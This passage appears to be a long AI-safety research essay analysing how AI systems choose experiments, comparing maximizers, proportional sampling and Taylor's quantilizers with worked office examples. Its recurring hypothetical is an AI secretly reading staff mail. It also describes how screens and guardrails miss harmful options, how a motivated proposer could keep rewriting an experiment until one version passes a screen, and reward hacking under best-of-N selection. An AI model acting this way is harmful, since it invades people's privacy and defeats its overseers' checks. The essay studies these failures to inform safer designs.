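If the rule takes the highest-scoring candidate that passes, it picks a harmful one whenever at least one of the ten harmful candidates passes. The probability of that is $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%.

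Now suppose the rule samples in proportion to score, and each harmful candidate scores ten times the mean. The ten together make up 10 × 10/10,000, or 1%, of the total score. The screen lets through about 1% of that share, so the rule picks a harmful experiment about 0.01% of the time.

| Choice rule | Harmful pick, no screen | Harmful pick, with screen | With screen, if the top 100 are harmful |
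|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | 100% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Sampling in proportion to score | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Sampling all candidates equally | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

Taking the maximum does so badly because each harmful candidate at the top has a separate chance to get past the screen, and only one needs to. If the ten are variants of one idea, so that the screen catches all of them or none, taking the maximum selects a harmful experiment only 1% of the time. Proportional sampling still selects one about 0.01% of the time.

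The advantage of sampling depends on a large supply of harmless alternatives, and the office has only three experiments. If the AI sampled them in proportion to their information about which system staff need, it would read the mail with probability 1/1.531, or 65%, before any screening. A trained generator might also fail to find many harmless candidates. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training can miss whole regions of good options, and compare the task to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. If the generator found a tenth of the harmless candidates and all ten harmful ones, the 0.01% would become 0.1%. Steeper sampling can increase the risk even more. With the full 10,000 candidates and equal scores for the harmless ones, sampling in proportion to the fifth power of the score raises the figure to 8.7%, almost as bad as the maximum.

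The 1% miss rate is also an assumption, and there is reason to expect a higher rate among the top-scoring experiments. Experiments tend to be expected to be very informative where the model's predictions are very uncertain, and its estimates of harm will be uncertain there too. The 2025 proposal addresses this by making the guardrail more conservative when its estimates are uncertain. That reduces the risk, but it also rejects many of the most informative experiments and so loses some of the benefit.

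The rule for rejecting actions can also let harmful or risky experiments through. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, designers name a harmful event, and the guardrail blocks an action if it raises the event's log-odds by at least a set threshold. (The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$.) With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block an experiment that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, a rise of 2.3 in log-odds, but pass one that raises it from 10% to 20%, a rise of 0.8. The guardrail can also miss the same unmodelled harms as the experiment's score. If the designers named physical injury as the harm, for example, an experiment that secretly read people's mail would pass because it injures nobody.

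The safety theorem that Bengio and colleagues prove in that paper bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many queries. The bound multiplies the largest share such predictors could make up among untrained predictors with a similar loss by the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that both factors are small, because the pattern is rare and nothing in the training rewards it. They explicitly exclude uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so the theorem does not cover a screen that misjudges one dangerous experiment.

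*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) makes a different objection to the screen, using results on computational hardness to argue that a filter cannot reliably block all harmful prompts to a more powerful AI. It also questions using one Scientist AI to check the experiments another proposes, since it is unclear why an AI that is trustworthy by design would need a second AI to filter it.

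The dilemma is weaker than the hardness results, because a trustworthy proposer can still suggest something dangerous by accident, and a check by a second system can catch such accidents. But the check helps much less if both systems learned from the same data and so have the same blind spots.

### What unlimited curiosity leads to

Exploration can become dangerous even if nobody asks an AI to maximize information. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that act, observe and receive rewards forever, without resets. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its situation at that time. The strong version requires the gap between the two to shrink to zero with probability 1 in every environment that a computer could simulate. The weak version requires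 only the gap's average over time to do so.

The theorem for the strong version implies that any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent must end up either destroyed or what the authors call "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any recurring, recognizable opportunity to bring about its destruction. They regard that as a severe loss, because an agent with normal abilities in the real world could always find some way to destroy itself.

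The proof shows that the agent has to try everything infinitely often. If it tried some course of action a thousand times and then stopped for good, its experience would not rule out an environment in which the next attempt brings maximal rewards forever. Because the agent must eventually do well in every possible environment, it has to try again. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004%.

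The argument depends on the "No Heaven" assumption, that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. Otherwise the agent could find such a way and reasonably stop exploring. The argument also assumes that the agent must eventually succeed in every computable environment. This requirement is very strong and no practical system meets it, so the theorem is better evidence against making it a research goal than against existing software.

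The result casts doubt on the idea that removing goals makes experiments safer. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, but with probability one half it never gives any. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, so it is worth doing. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so AIXI keeps choosing the action that gives 0.5. AIXI stops exploring because it weighs information against reward. Two of the asymptotically optimal agents in the paper, BayesExp and Inq, have exploratory periods in which they seek as much information as possible, whatever the reward.

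### Letting a mentor choose how to explore

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's alternative is an agent called Mentee, which normally maximizes expected reward but at times hands control to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Expected information gain therefore helps determine when Mentee explores, while the mentor chooses the exploratory actions. If the mentor's behavior in a given situation serves as the base distribution, every exploratory action has a selection factor of exactly 1.

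Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor provably goes to zero, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Both proofs assume that Mentee gives the true environment and the mentor's true policy nonzero prior probability, and that it gives little weight to the very distant future.

They also tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden rewards and with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The test is small, and a mentor who knows every trap is a generous assumption.

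Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that human mentors have another advantage over human reviewers. A reviewer can veto only the dangers they recognize, but a mentor may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they would not see the danger when shown it. The Scientist AI lacks this protection because it depends on somebody or something recognizing a bad experiment.

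But Mentee does not leave all experiments to the mentor. When it isn't deferring, it picks the plan with the highest expected reward over all the environments it considers possible, and that plan can include finding things out, as when AIXI tries the uncertain action early because doing so is worthwhile. In the office, Mentee could read the mail in pursuit of reward, without treating this as exploration. Mentee's designers acknowledge that only the exploration is safe and that Mentee might still destroy itself while exploiting what it believes.

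*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an earlier agent that narrows this gap, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes reward only for the current episode, which ends before the door opens, so changing the outside world cannot increase its reward for that episode. It also plans with the single most probable model of its environment, so its planning gives no value to finding out which model is true, although it might still investigate something uncertain within that model. A human mentor chooses all the actions in exploratory episodes.

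BoMAI explores in episode $i$ with probability $p_i=\min\{1,\eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i\}$, where $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the expected information gain from an episode under the mentor and $\eta$ is a constant that the designers set. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i p_i^2\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}.$$

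Here $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the agent's prior $w$, and $w(\pi^h)$ and $w(\mu)$ are the prior probabilities of the mentor's true policy and the true environment.

This holds because the agent has a limited amount to learn. On average, an episode yields at least the probability of exploring times the information gained from exploring, which is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. The total gain cannot exceed the uncertainty the agent started with, so the sum of the $p_i^2$, averaged over the agent's prior, is at most $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. The denominator appears because the guarantee has to hold in the real environment, to which the prior may have assigned a low probability.

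The bound can be very loose. Suppose 1,000 environments have equal prior probability, as do 1,000 mentor policies, which gives an entropy of 13.8 nats, and let $\eta=0.1$. The average over the prior is then at most 1.38, but the bound for the real environment is 1.38 million. That would allow an exploration probability above 10% in as many as 138 million episodes.

The theorem also limits the sum of the squared exploration probabilities, not the number of exploratory episodes. If the probability were $1/i$ in episode $i$, the squares would add up to only 1.64, yet the agent would explore about 14 times in the first million episodes and would never stop entirely. So the mentor would be needed less often over time, but the theorem does not limit the mentor's total work.

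Relying on a mentor limits BoMAI's exploration, because it never tries an exploratory action that the mentor would not take. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter think BoMAI could still far exceed human performance, because people probably learn only a fraction of what their observations contain. They suggest that, given enough relevant data, it might propose groundbreaking cancer research even if its mentor was not especially good at the subject. They call this speculation. Their claim is plausible for questions that existing data can answer, but not for those that need an experiment nobody has thought of.

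### Exploring only where it is known to be safe

People can also restrict exploration by fixing which experiments are allowed and letting the AI choose freely among them. If the office AI may use only trials, surveys and device logs, even hard optimization leads to nothing worse than a trial. The AI loses the extra 0.1 that the mail would have provided. This approach works well when people can list the safe options in advance.

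When they can't, the system needs a test for safety. Cohen, Catt and Hutter survey several, including a rule that allows an action only if the agent can probably return to its current state afterward, and another that allows an action only if it leads to a state similar to ones the agent has already seen. The first rule suits a robot near a cliff but does badly in the office, because secretly reading mail leaves every mailbox as it was and the AI can go straight back to what it was doing. The second depends on how similarity is measured, and a computer's measure may show little difference between opening a mail archive and opening a device log.

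They also describe an agent by Kosoy that takes an action in a state only if it has seen its mentor take that action in that state. This builds the safe set from what careful people actually do. But careful staff in the office read mail 1% of the time, so an AI that watches 100 cases has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. After that, reading mail is allowed, and a maximizer inside the safe set will do it every time, which is again a selection factor of 100. Whether this matters depends on why the staff read mail in that one case, perhaps with permission or in an emergency, and the rule doesn't take the reason into account unless it is part of the state.

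### When people run what the system suggests

Bengio and colleagues' own 2025 paper contains the main objection to keeping experiment choice apart from goals. They note that an AI that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who act on its answers, so it can count as an agent that acts indirectly. Likewise, people who run the experiments a system suggests are carrying out its choices.

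If a program always recommends reading the mail and staff always comply, reading the mail has a selection factor of 100, the same as if the AI had opened the mailboxes itself. If staff refuse nine times out of ten, the factor falls to 10. That improvement comes from the staff's judgment, which they would have exercised whether or not the program had goals. The two-step identity also doesn't depend on who performs each step, since it compares only the payoffs of plans.

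The best reply is that selection does take place, but is less dangerous when the proposer has no stake in the outcome. A proposer that benefits when people run its experiments has a reason to hide side effects, flatter the reviewers and make its next proposal more likely to be accepted. A disinterested predictor has no such reason, so people can ask it what else an experiment would do and, if training has worked, get its honest estimate.

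This supports treating the 1% miss rate in the screening example as fixed. A proposer that wanted its harmful experiment approved could keep rewriting it until a version passed. If each version had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 63% with 100 versions and more than 99% with 500.

The reply is convincing about motives, but choosing the highest-scoring candidate can produce the same result without any motive. Suppose the 10,000 candidates include 500 versions of a harmful idea, all scoring above every harmless experiment. Taking the best candidate that passes the screen then picks a harmful version more than 99% of the time, even though nobody rewrote anything to fool the screen. If the 500 score ten times the mean, sampling in proportion to score picks a harmful version about 1% of the time.

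## The case for quantilizing the choice of experiment

Always running the top-scoring experiment can do harm even when nobody involved intends it. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer addresses this by limiting how much more likely any option is to be chosen than it would be in ordinary practice, so nobody has to recognize the harmful options first. Taylor described the rule in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2015).

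### The rule

A quantilizer needs a score for every option, a base distribution $b$ and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the options from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the list, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches $q$.
3. Pick at random among the options reached so far, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last one only partly fits under $q$, count only the part that fits.

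When $q=1$, the rule samples from the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks toward 0, its choice approaches the best option the base distribution can produce.

For the office, the base distribution can be what careful staff do (the first row of the table below). With $q=0.1$, the AI samples from the top tenth of that distribution, ranked by value of information. Reading mail accounts for one of those ten percentage points, and the trial accounts for the other nine.

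| $q$ | Reads mail | Runs trial | Reads logs | Expected value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the staff) | 1% | 79% | 20% | 0.321 |
| 0.8 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 0% | 0.401 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.410 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |

Very gentle selection provides most of the benefit here because it excludes the logs. Lowering $q$ from 0.8 to 0.1 adds only 0.009 to the expected score but makes mail reading eight times as likely.

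These probabilities do not depend on the stakes, because a quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, and multiplying every score by 100 does not change their order. A fixed penalty for reading mail, by contrast, fails once the stakes are high enough. A quantilizer also handles close substitutes better. If careful people rarely read staff chat messages either, it limits the probability of that option too, even if nobody thought to ban it.

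### Why harm rises by at most 1/q

Options above the cutoff get probability $b(x)/q$, the option at the cutoff gets that much or less, and the rest get 0. No selection factor can therefore exceed $1/q$. Let $h(x)\ge 0$ be a harm that the score leaves out. Its expected size under the quantilizer's choice probabilities $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]=\sum_x \pi(x)h(x)\;\le\;\sum_x \frac{b(x)}{q}\,h(x)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{b}[h].$$

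With $q=0.1$, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of ordinary practice, and with $q=0.01$ at most 100 times. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that designers can also work backward from the harm they will accept. If ordinary practice does an average harm of 0.001 and the designers will tolerate 0.05, they can set $q$ to 0.001/0.05, or 0.02.

The proof's only assumption, that $h$ is never negative, excludes the common case where some experiments have unlisted benefits. Suppose 90% of ordinary experiments have an unlisted benefit of 1, such as a chance discovery, and the other 10% have an unlisted harm of 10. The two nearly cancel, for an average loss of 0.1. If the harmful tenth scores highest, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ runs only those experiments and loses 10, a hundred times the ordinary loss. The bound still holds for the harms alone, which rise from an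 average of 1 in ordinary practice to 10, but the quantilizer also loses the benefits that used to offset them.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's guarantee to this case. If the unlisted effects of ordinary practice average no worse than $-k$, and no unlisted benefit exceeds $c$, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus

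$$\frac{k}{q}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

With $k=0.1$, $c=1$ and $q=0.1$ this comes to 10, exactly the loss in the example.

### The worst case the rule guards against

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better in a particular worst case. Arbital describes this case as a contest with an adversary who can make any outcome as bad as they like, as long as ordinary behavior does not become too bad on average.

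Suppose designers know only that the average harm of ordinary practice is at most $k$. Take any choice rule, and let $x^*$ be the option with its largest selection factor, $s$. The adversary can put a harm of $k/b(x^*)$ on that option and none on the others. Ordinary practice then does an average harm of exactly $k$, while the rule does

$$\pi(x^*)\cdot\frac{k}{b(x^*)}=s\,k.$$

A rule that guarantees harm of at most $k/q$ must therefore keep every selection factor at or below $1/q$. Among the rules that do so, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, because it raises the probability of the best option to its limit, then that of the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

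It also follows that a rule has no guarantee if it sometimes picks an option that the base distribution never produces. Carey notes that this affects many compromises between imitation and optimization. If actions vary continuously, any single one has a base probability of 0, so a rule that settles on one action has no limit on its losses. One such rule maximizes a weighted sum of the score and a bonus for ordinary behavior. In theory, this problem applies to the many experiments with continuous settings, such as a dose or a sensor's position, but the worst case is contrived, since it requires a dose of 5.00 milligrams to be disastrous and one of 5.01 to be harmless.

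The quantilizer's advantage also depends on which unlisted effects are possible. Carey finds that if hidden losses have a limit and hidden gains do not, the best guarantee comes from either taking the top-scoring option or copying the base distribution, not from anything in between. If neither has a limit, only copying has a guarantee. So an AI choosing among runs of a sealed simulation, where the worst hidden loss is a few wasted hours, may do best to take the top-scoring run. In the forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey puts fully general, autonomous tasks among those with no limit on either losses or gains, because their distant effects could be enormously good or bad. Quantilizing suits tasks between these two, where an option can turn out much worse than it looks but not much better.

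### A thousand experiments

Taylor and Carey deal with actions in general, not the choice of experiments, so the next example is my application of their theorem, not their own result. Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible experiments that are equally likely in ordinary practice, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. The highest-scoring one is secretly reading mail, which does an unmodelled harm of 100, and the others do no unmodelled harm.

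| Choice rule | Expected score | Expected harm | Score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.5$ | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | 0.475 | 1 | −0.525 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.01$ | 0.498 | 10 | −9.5 |
| Maximizer | 0.5 | 100 | −99.5 |

The quantilizer with $q=0.1$ scores 5% lower than the maximizer but avoids 99% of the harm, which is the main attraction of the rule. Many experiments near the top of a long list are almost equally good, so choosing the very best adds little.

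The last column is less flattering. If score and harm are in the same units, the quantilizer with $q=0.1$ still does more harm than good, and copying ordinary practice would be better. Let $k$ be the average harm in ordinary practice, which is 0.1 here. The score minus the harm is then roughly

$$0.5-0.25q-\frac{k}{q},$$

which is largest at $q=2\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.63. If reading mail did a harm of 2.5 instead of 100, $k$ would be 0.0025 and the best $q$ would be 0.1. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ beats copying only if the harm is below about 25. So there is no generally safe value of $q$, and designers who cannot estimate the harm in ordinary practice cannot tell whether they have set it too low.

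Assuming that the top-scoring experiment is the harmful one also favors the quantilizer over the maximizer. If the harmful experiment were equally likely to have any rank, the maximizer would pick it one time in a thousand, for an expected harm of 0.1, the same as every other rule in the table. The maximizer would then be the best choice. Quantilizing is worthwhile only when there is reason to expect harmful experiments near the top. There often is such a reason, because the experiments that careful people avoid tend to be unusually informative.

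### Corrupted rewards, and some tests

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with an analogy to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on randomly ordered lists but slow on certain others. Programmers who can't trust the order shuffle the list first. Random choice likewise achieves nothing if faulty rewards are scattered at random, but it helps if the faults are exactly where a maximizer would go.

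Their agent sees a reward between 0 and 1 in each state of its environment, but in some states that reward is wrong. For example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward, so a robot that maximizes observed reward stays in the shower. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays in it.

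If at most 0.1% of states are faulty, the best threshold is about 0.968. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful enough for at least 3.2% of all states to reach this threshold, so at most 3.2% of the states that reach it are faulty. The agent therefore has a probability of at least 0.968 of receiving a true reward of at least 0.968. Its average true reward is then at least 0.938, which is within about 0.06 of the maximum. Under the same conditions, maximizing agents can miss nearly all of the reward. The result depends on good states far outnumbering faulty ones. If 10% of states were faulty, the shortfall could be as large as 0.53 by the same formula.

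They also warn against sampling from a list whose entries share one fault. Many different plans may get their reward from the same faulty state, and choosing randomly among those plans doesn't avoid it. Similarly, the experiment designs on a list might differ in timing and sample size but all involve reading the mail. To avoid this problem, they define a more general agent that samples among plans that draw their rewards from different states, but they consider it impractical to build because of the data and computation it would need.

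Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a score that differs from what the designer wants. In Mountain Car, for example, the designer wants the car to reach the finish quickly, but the score rewards being far to the right, so an agent trained on the score parks on the right-hand hill. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction of recorded human play. They beat the score-maximizing agents on all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation of all the recordings on one task, a hopping robot with $q=0.01$, and somewhat worse on the other two.

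One of those two was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, but the tests used neural networks trained on limited data. The top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games, for example, is only about four games. The tests support quantilizing over maximizing a bad score, but not over copying people.

More recent work studies language models that draw several answers and return the one that scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how true quality can rise as selection gets stronger, then fall beyond a critical point. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that penalizing answers that are unlikely under the original model can prevent this fall. They also prove that, with the right number of draws, the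 method is already optimal without the penalty when judged by how often its answers win comparisons. The right strength of selection is hard to find, however. Demski and Garrabrant make this complaint about quantilizers, since lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

### What the base distribution must contain

Quantilized experiments are safe only if the average harm of ordinary practice is still tolerable when multiplied by $1/q$. For them to be useful as well, ordinary practice must include useful experiments often enough that they make up most of the top fraction $q$.

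The second condition is demanding, because the limit on harmful options applies equally to good ones. If useful experiments make up a share $p$ of ordinary practice, the quantilizer picks one with probability at most $p/q$. Suppose researchers would run the experiment that settles an open scientific question once in a million attempts. With $q=0.1$, the AI runs it at most once in 100,000. To run it half the time, the AI needs $q=0.000002$, and the guarantee then allows 500,000 times the ordinary harm, so an average harm of 0.001 could become 500.

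New science often depends on experiments like this. If researchers already ran the decisive experiment regularly, they would probably have the answer. Arbital raises a similar concern that a quantilizer may fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable given the current situation.

How much this matters depends on what is new about the experiment. Suppose a laboratory robot can test any of 100,000 compounds in identical sealed plates. Most are untested, but each test is about as safe as the next. If the base distribution gives every compound the same probability, tested or not, a quantilizer with $q=0.001$ picks at random from the best hundred. This doesn't raise the expected harm, because the harm doesn't depend on the compound. Quantilizing therefore works well for a new instance of a familiar experiment, but badly for a new kind of experiment, where the base distribution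 provides little evidence about safety.

*When to use quantilization* adds two more conditions. The score has to rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation, and the AI must not make rare, unrecorded benefits less common. It also requires people to convey everything important through either the score or their behavior, because a teacher who forgets to list a possible mistake should still rarely make it. This is plausible for routine laboratory work, but less so when the AI can run experiments that people avoid only because they lack the skill or equipment, since their behavior is then no evidence about whether those experiments are safe.

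Quantilizing also needs a base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted one would come from. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) find a problem with the obvious answer, which is to train a model to predict what careful people do. They study agents that are rewarded for their actions but penalized for straying from such a model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the selection factor. They prove that if the model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, the penalty cannot reliably control an advanced agent. Current systems are too weak to show this exact failure, but the researchers fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the result is relevant in practice.

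A quantilizer can have the same weakness. Suppose careful staff never read mail, and a model is trained on 1,000 cases they handled. Those cases don't prove that the staff never would, and Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for events not yet seen, gives a chance of 1 in 1,002. A quantilizer that uses this estimate with $q=0.1$ reads mail about 1% of the time, and with $q=0.001$ it does so almost every time. The selection factors stay within their limits relative to the model, but the factor for reading mail has no finite value relative to the real staff, so the guarantee no longer applies. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which would rule out actions that the trusted person might never take.

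It is uncertain whether anyone can build a quantilizer at scale. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea more a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and a researcher at Forethought says that how to train one is an open problem. Choosing from a list of experiments is much easier, since a short program can sort the list by score and draw at random from the top. When there are too many experiments to list, the program can sample 1,000 from the base distribution, score them and pick one of the best 100 at random. Scoring is the difficulty, because information gain takes a lot of computation and $q=0.000002$ would require at least 500,000 scored samples for each choice.

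### When the chosen experiment builds an optimizer

Even if a quantilizer chooses mildly, it might select an experiment that consists of launching a process that optimizes hard.

MIRI answers that maximizing is a good way to reach a threshold but not necessarily to quantilize. If the base distribution treats handing decisions to a maximizer as "bizarre", the quantilizer will rarely do so, however well that option scores. According to Arbital, a quantilizer similarly differs from an agent that accepts any good-enough plan, which would be just as willing to turn itself into a maximizer, or build a more powerful optimizer, as to follow any other such plan. Demski and Garrabrant are less reassured, writing that a quantilizer "has no special reason to preserve" its own rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

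The two views conflict less than they seem to. MIRI's argument puts an upper bound on how often a quantilizer builds a maximizer. If careful people do so once in 10,000 projects, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ does so at most once in 1,000. This bound is low because careful people rarely build maximizers, and nothing in the quantilizing rule favors mild successors. Suppose people routinely build successors, and one in ten of these is a maximizer. If the maximizers score highest, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ choosing among successors will always build a maximizer.

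Arbital's rule is also somewhat different. Its quantilizer aims for a range of good outcomes and avoids narrowing the future too much. Starting a maximizer narrows the future a lot, so a rule about outcomes could count against a plan to start one. Taylor's rule limits the probability of the action, regardless of how narrowly the action then steers events. Arbital describes stability under self-modification as the key unsolved part of mild optimization, and says the optimizing power of anything an AI builds should count toward the AI's own.

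The defense that delegating to a maximizer would be bizarre is weak for experiments, because the standard methods of experimental design work by maximizing a score, and careful researchers may well leave their choices to software that does this. If a fifth of them delegate, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ can delegate every time. Whether that is dangerous depends on how wide a range of experiments the software can choose from.

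The 1/q guarantee covers some of this, because the harm $h(x)$ can include everything that follows from an option, including what a successor later does. If careful people sometimes launch automated experiments and those do little harm, the bound covers them. But this holds only if the AI's option is the same as theirs. If people launch a program they wrote, and the AI launches a far more capable one under the same description, the people's safety record is little evidence that the AI's program is safe. Designers can avoid this problem by listing only single tests and letting the AI choose again after each result. The AI can then still adapt to what it learns, but it makes many quantilized choices, and the bound for a single choice does not cover the whole series.

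## Whether a mild final decision makes the choice of experiment mild

Designers could quantilize only the AI's final decision, such as which office system to install, and leave the choice of experiment to standard software. This would be simpler than quantilizing both, and it might seem to be enough. An AI that won't reliably take the best action has less use for knowing which action is best, so it may have little reason to run extreme experiments to find out.

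A quantilizer makes less use of information than a maximizer does, but it still makes some. Good's theorem shows that free information never lowers a maximizer's expected payoff. The same is true of a quantilizer whose base distribution stays fixed. The results about quantilizers below are derived here from Good's theorem and Taylor's rule, and neither Good nor Taylor published them.

### Good's theorem

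Philosophers usually credit the theorem to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that Janina Hosiasson proved it in 1931. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s but never published it.

The theorem holds because an agent that gathers information first can still take the action it would have chosen without it. But the guarantee holds only on average, so true information can still do harm in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so they stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, going out averages 10, so they go, and if it turns out to be windy they get 6 instead of 8. Finding out whether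 it is raining is still worth about 1.33 on average, because the gain in sun outweighs the loss in wind.

### The same result for a quantilizer

Let $b(a)$ be the base distribution over final actions, which is separate from any base distribution over experiments. Taylor's rule gives the highest expected score of any rule that keeps every selection factor at or below $1/q$. With belief $p$ about the unknown, the quantilizer's expected payoff is therefore

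$$Q_q(p)=\max_{\pi(a)\le b(a)/q}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[U(a,\theta)],$$

where the probabilities $\pi(a)$ add up to 1. The value of an experiment to the quantilizer is its average payoff after the result, minus its payoff before:

$$\mathrm{VOI}_q(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\big[Q_q(p_y)\big]-Q_q(p),$$

with $p_y$ for the posterior after result $y$. Three steps show that this is never negative.

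1. Fix one permitted set of probabilities $\pi$. Its expected payoff is an average over states, weighted by belief, so it is linear in belief.
2. $Q_q$ is the maximum of these linear functions, which makes it convex. A convex function's value at an average of several beliefs is at most the average of its values at those beliefs.
3. The posteriors average to the prior. By Jensen's inequality, which extends the property in step 2 to any random quantity, $\mathbb{E}[Q_q(p_y)]\ge Q_q(p)$.

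Skyrms gives this convexity argument for maximizers. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex functions* that the sum of the $r$ largest numbers in a list is convex, because it is the maximum sum over all ways of picking $r$ of them. This extends the argument to quantilizers, because with $n$ equally likely actions and $q=r/n$, the quantilizer's payoff is that sum divided by $r$.

A quantilizer is in effect a maximizer restricted to permitted mixtures of actions, so the two-step-plan identity also applies to it. Software that maximizes $\mathrm{VOI}_q$ therefore finds the first step of the best plan whose second step is quantilized.

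### What the mail is worth to a quantilizer

Suppose each office system comes in a full and a basic edition. The full edition of the right system has a value of 1, its basic edition has a value of 0.6, and either edition of the wrong system has a value of 0. The four possible installations are equally likely in ordinary practice.

| Installation | Payoff if staff need A | Payoff if staff need B | Expected payoff at 50/50 |
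|---|---|---|---|
| Full A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Basic A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Full B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Basic B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With $q=0.5$, the AI picks at random between the two installations that look best. Before any experiment, those are full A and full B, with an expected payoff of 0.5. If the mail shows that staff need A, the best two are full A and basic A, which average 0.8. Reading the mail is therefore worth 0.3 to this quantilizer. A maximizer would gain 0.5, going from 0.5 to 1.

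The same calculation works for other values of $q$, for the trial that is right 90% of the time, and for a weaker test that is right 60% of the time.

| Final decision | Weak test | Trial | Reading mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.5$ | 0 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.75$ | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Copying ordinary practice, $q=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trial and the mail lose value as the final decision gets milder, while the weak test's value drops to 0 at $q=0.5$ and recovers slightly at $q=0.75$. The mail is worth the most until $q$ reaches 1, when the AI ignores what it learns and every experiment is worthless. Pettigrew describes a more general result of Hosiasson's, that a source of information at least as informative as another is never worth less to a maximizer. Convexity gives the same result for quantilizers, so whatever the numbers, no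 experiment can be worth more than one that settles the question completely.

Standard software would therefore read the mail at every $q$ below 1 in the table. If careful staff read it 1% of the time, the selection factor is 100, the same as for an AI that maximizes throughout. When $q=0.5$, the quantilizer's guarantee limits the harm from the installation to twice the ordinary level, but it doesn't cover the harm from reading the mail, because the mail is read before the quantilizer chooses anything.

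A mild final decision makes a listed penalty slightly more effective. At $q=0.5$, the mail's lead over the trial falls from 0.1 to 0.08, so a fixed privacy penalty of 0.2 outweighs that lead until the stakes reach 2.5 instead of 2. But there is also a change in the other direction. The weak test becomes worthless at $q=0.5$, because the AI would choose between full A and full B whatever the test showed, while the quantilizer can still benefit from evidence strong enough to change its shortlist.

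### When a quantilizer wants information more than a maximizer does

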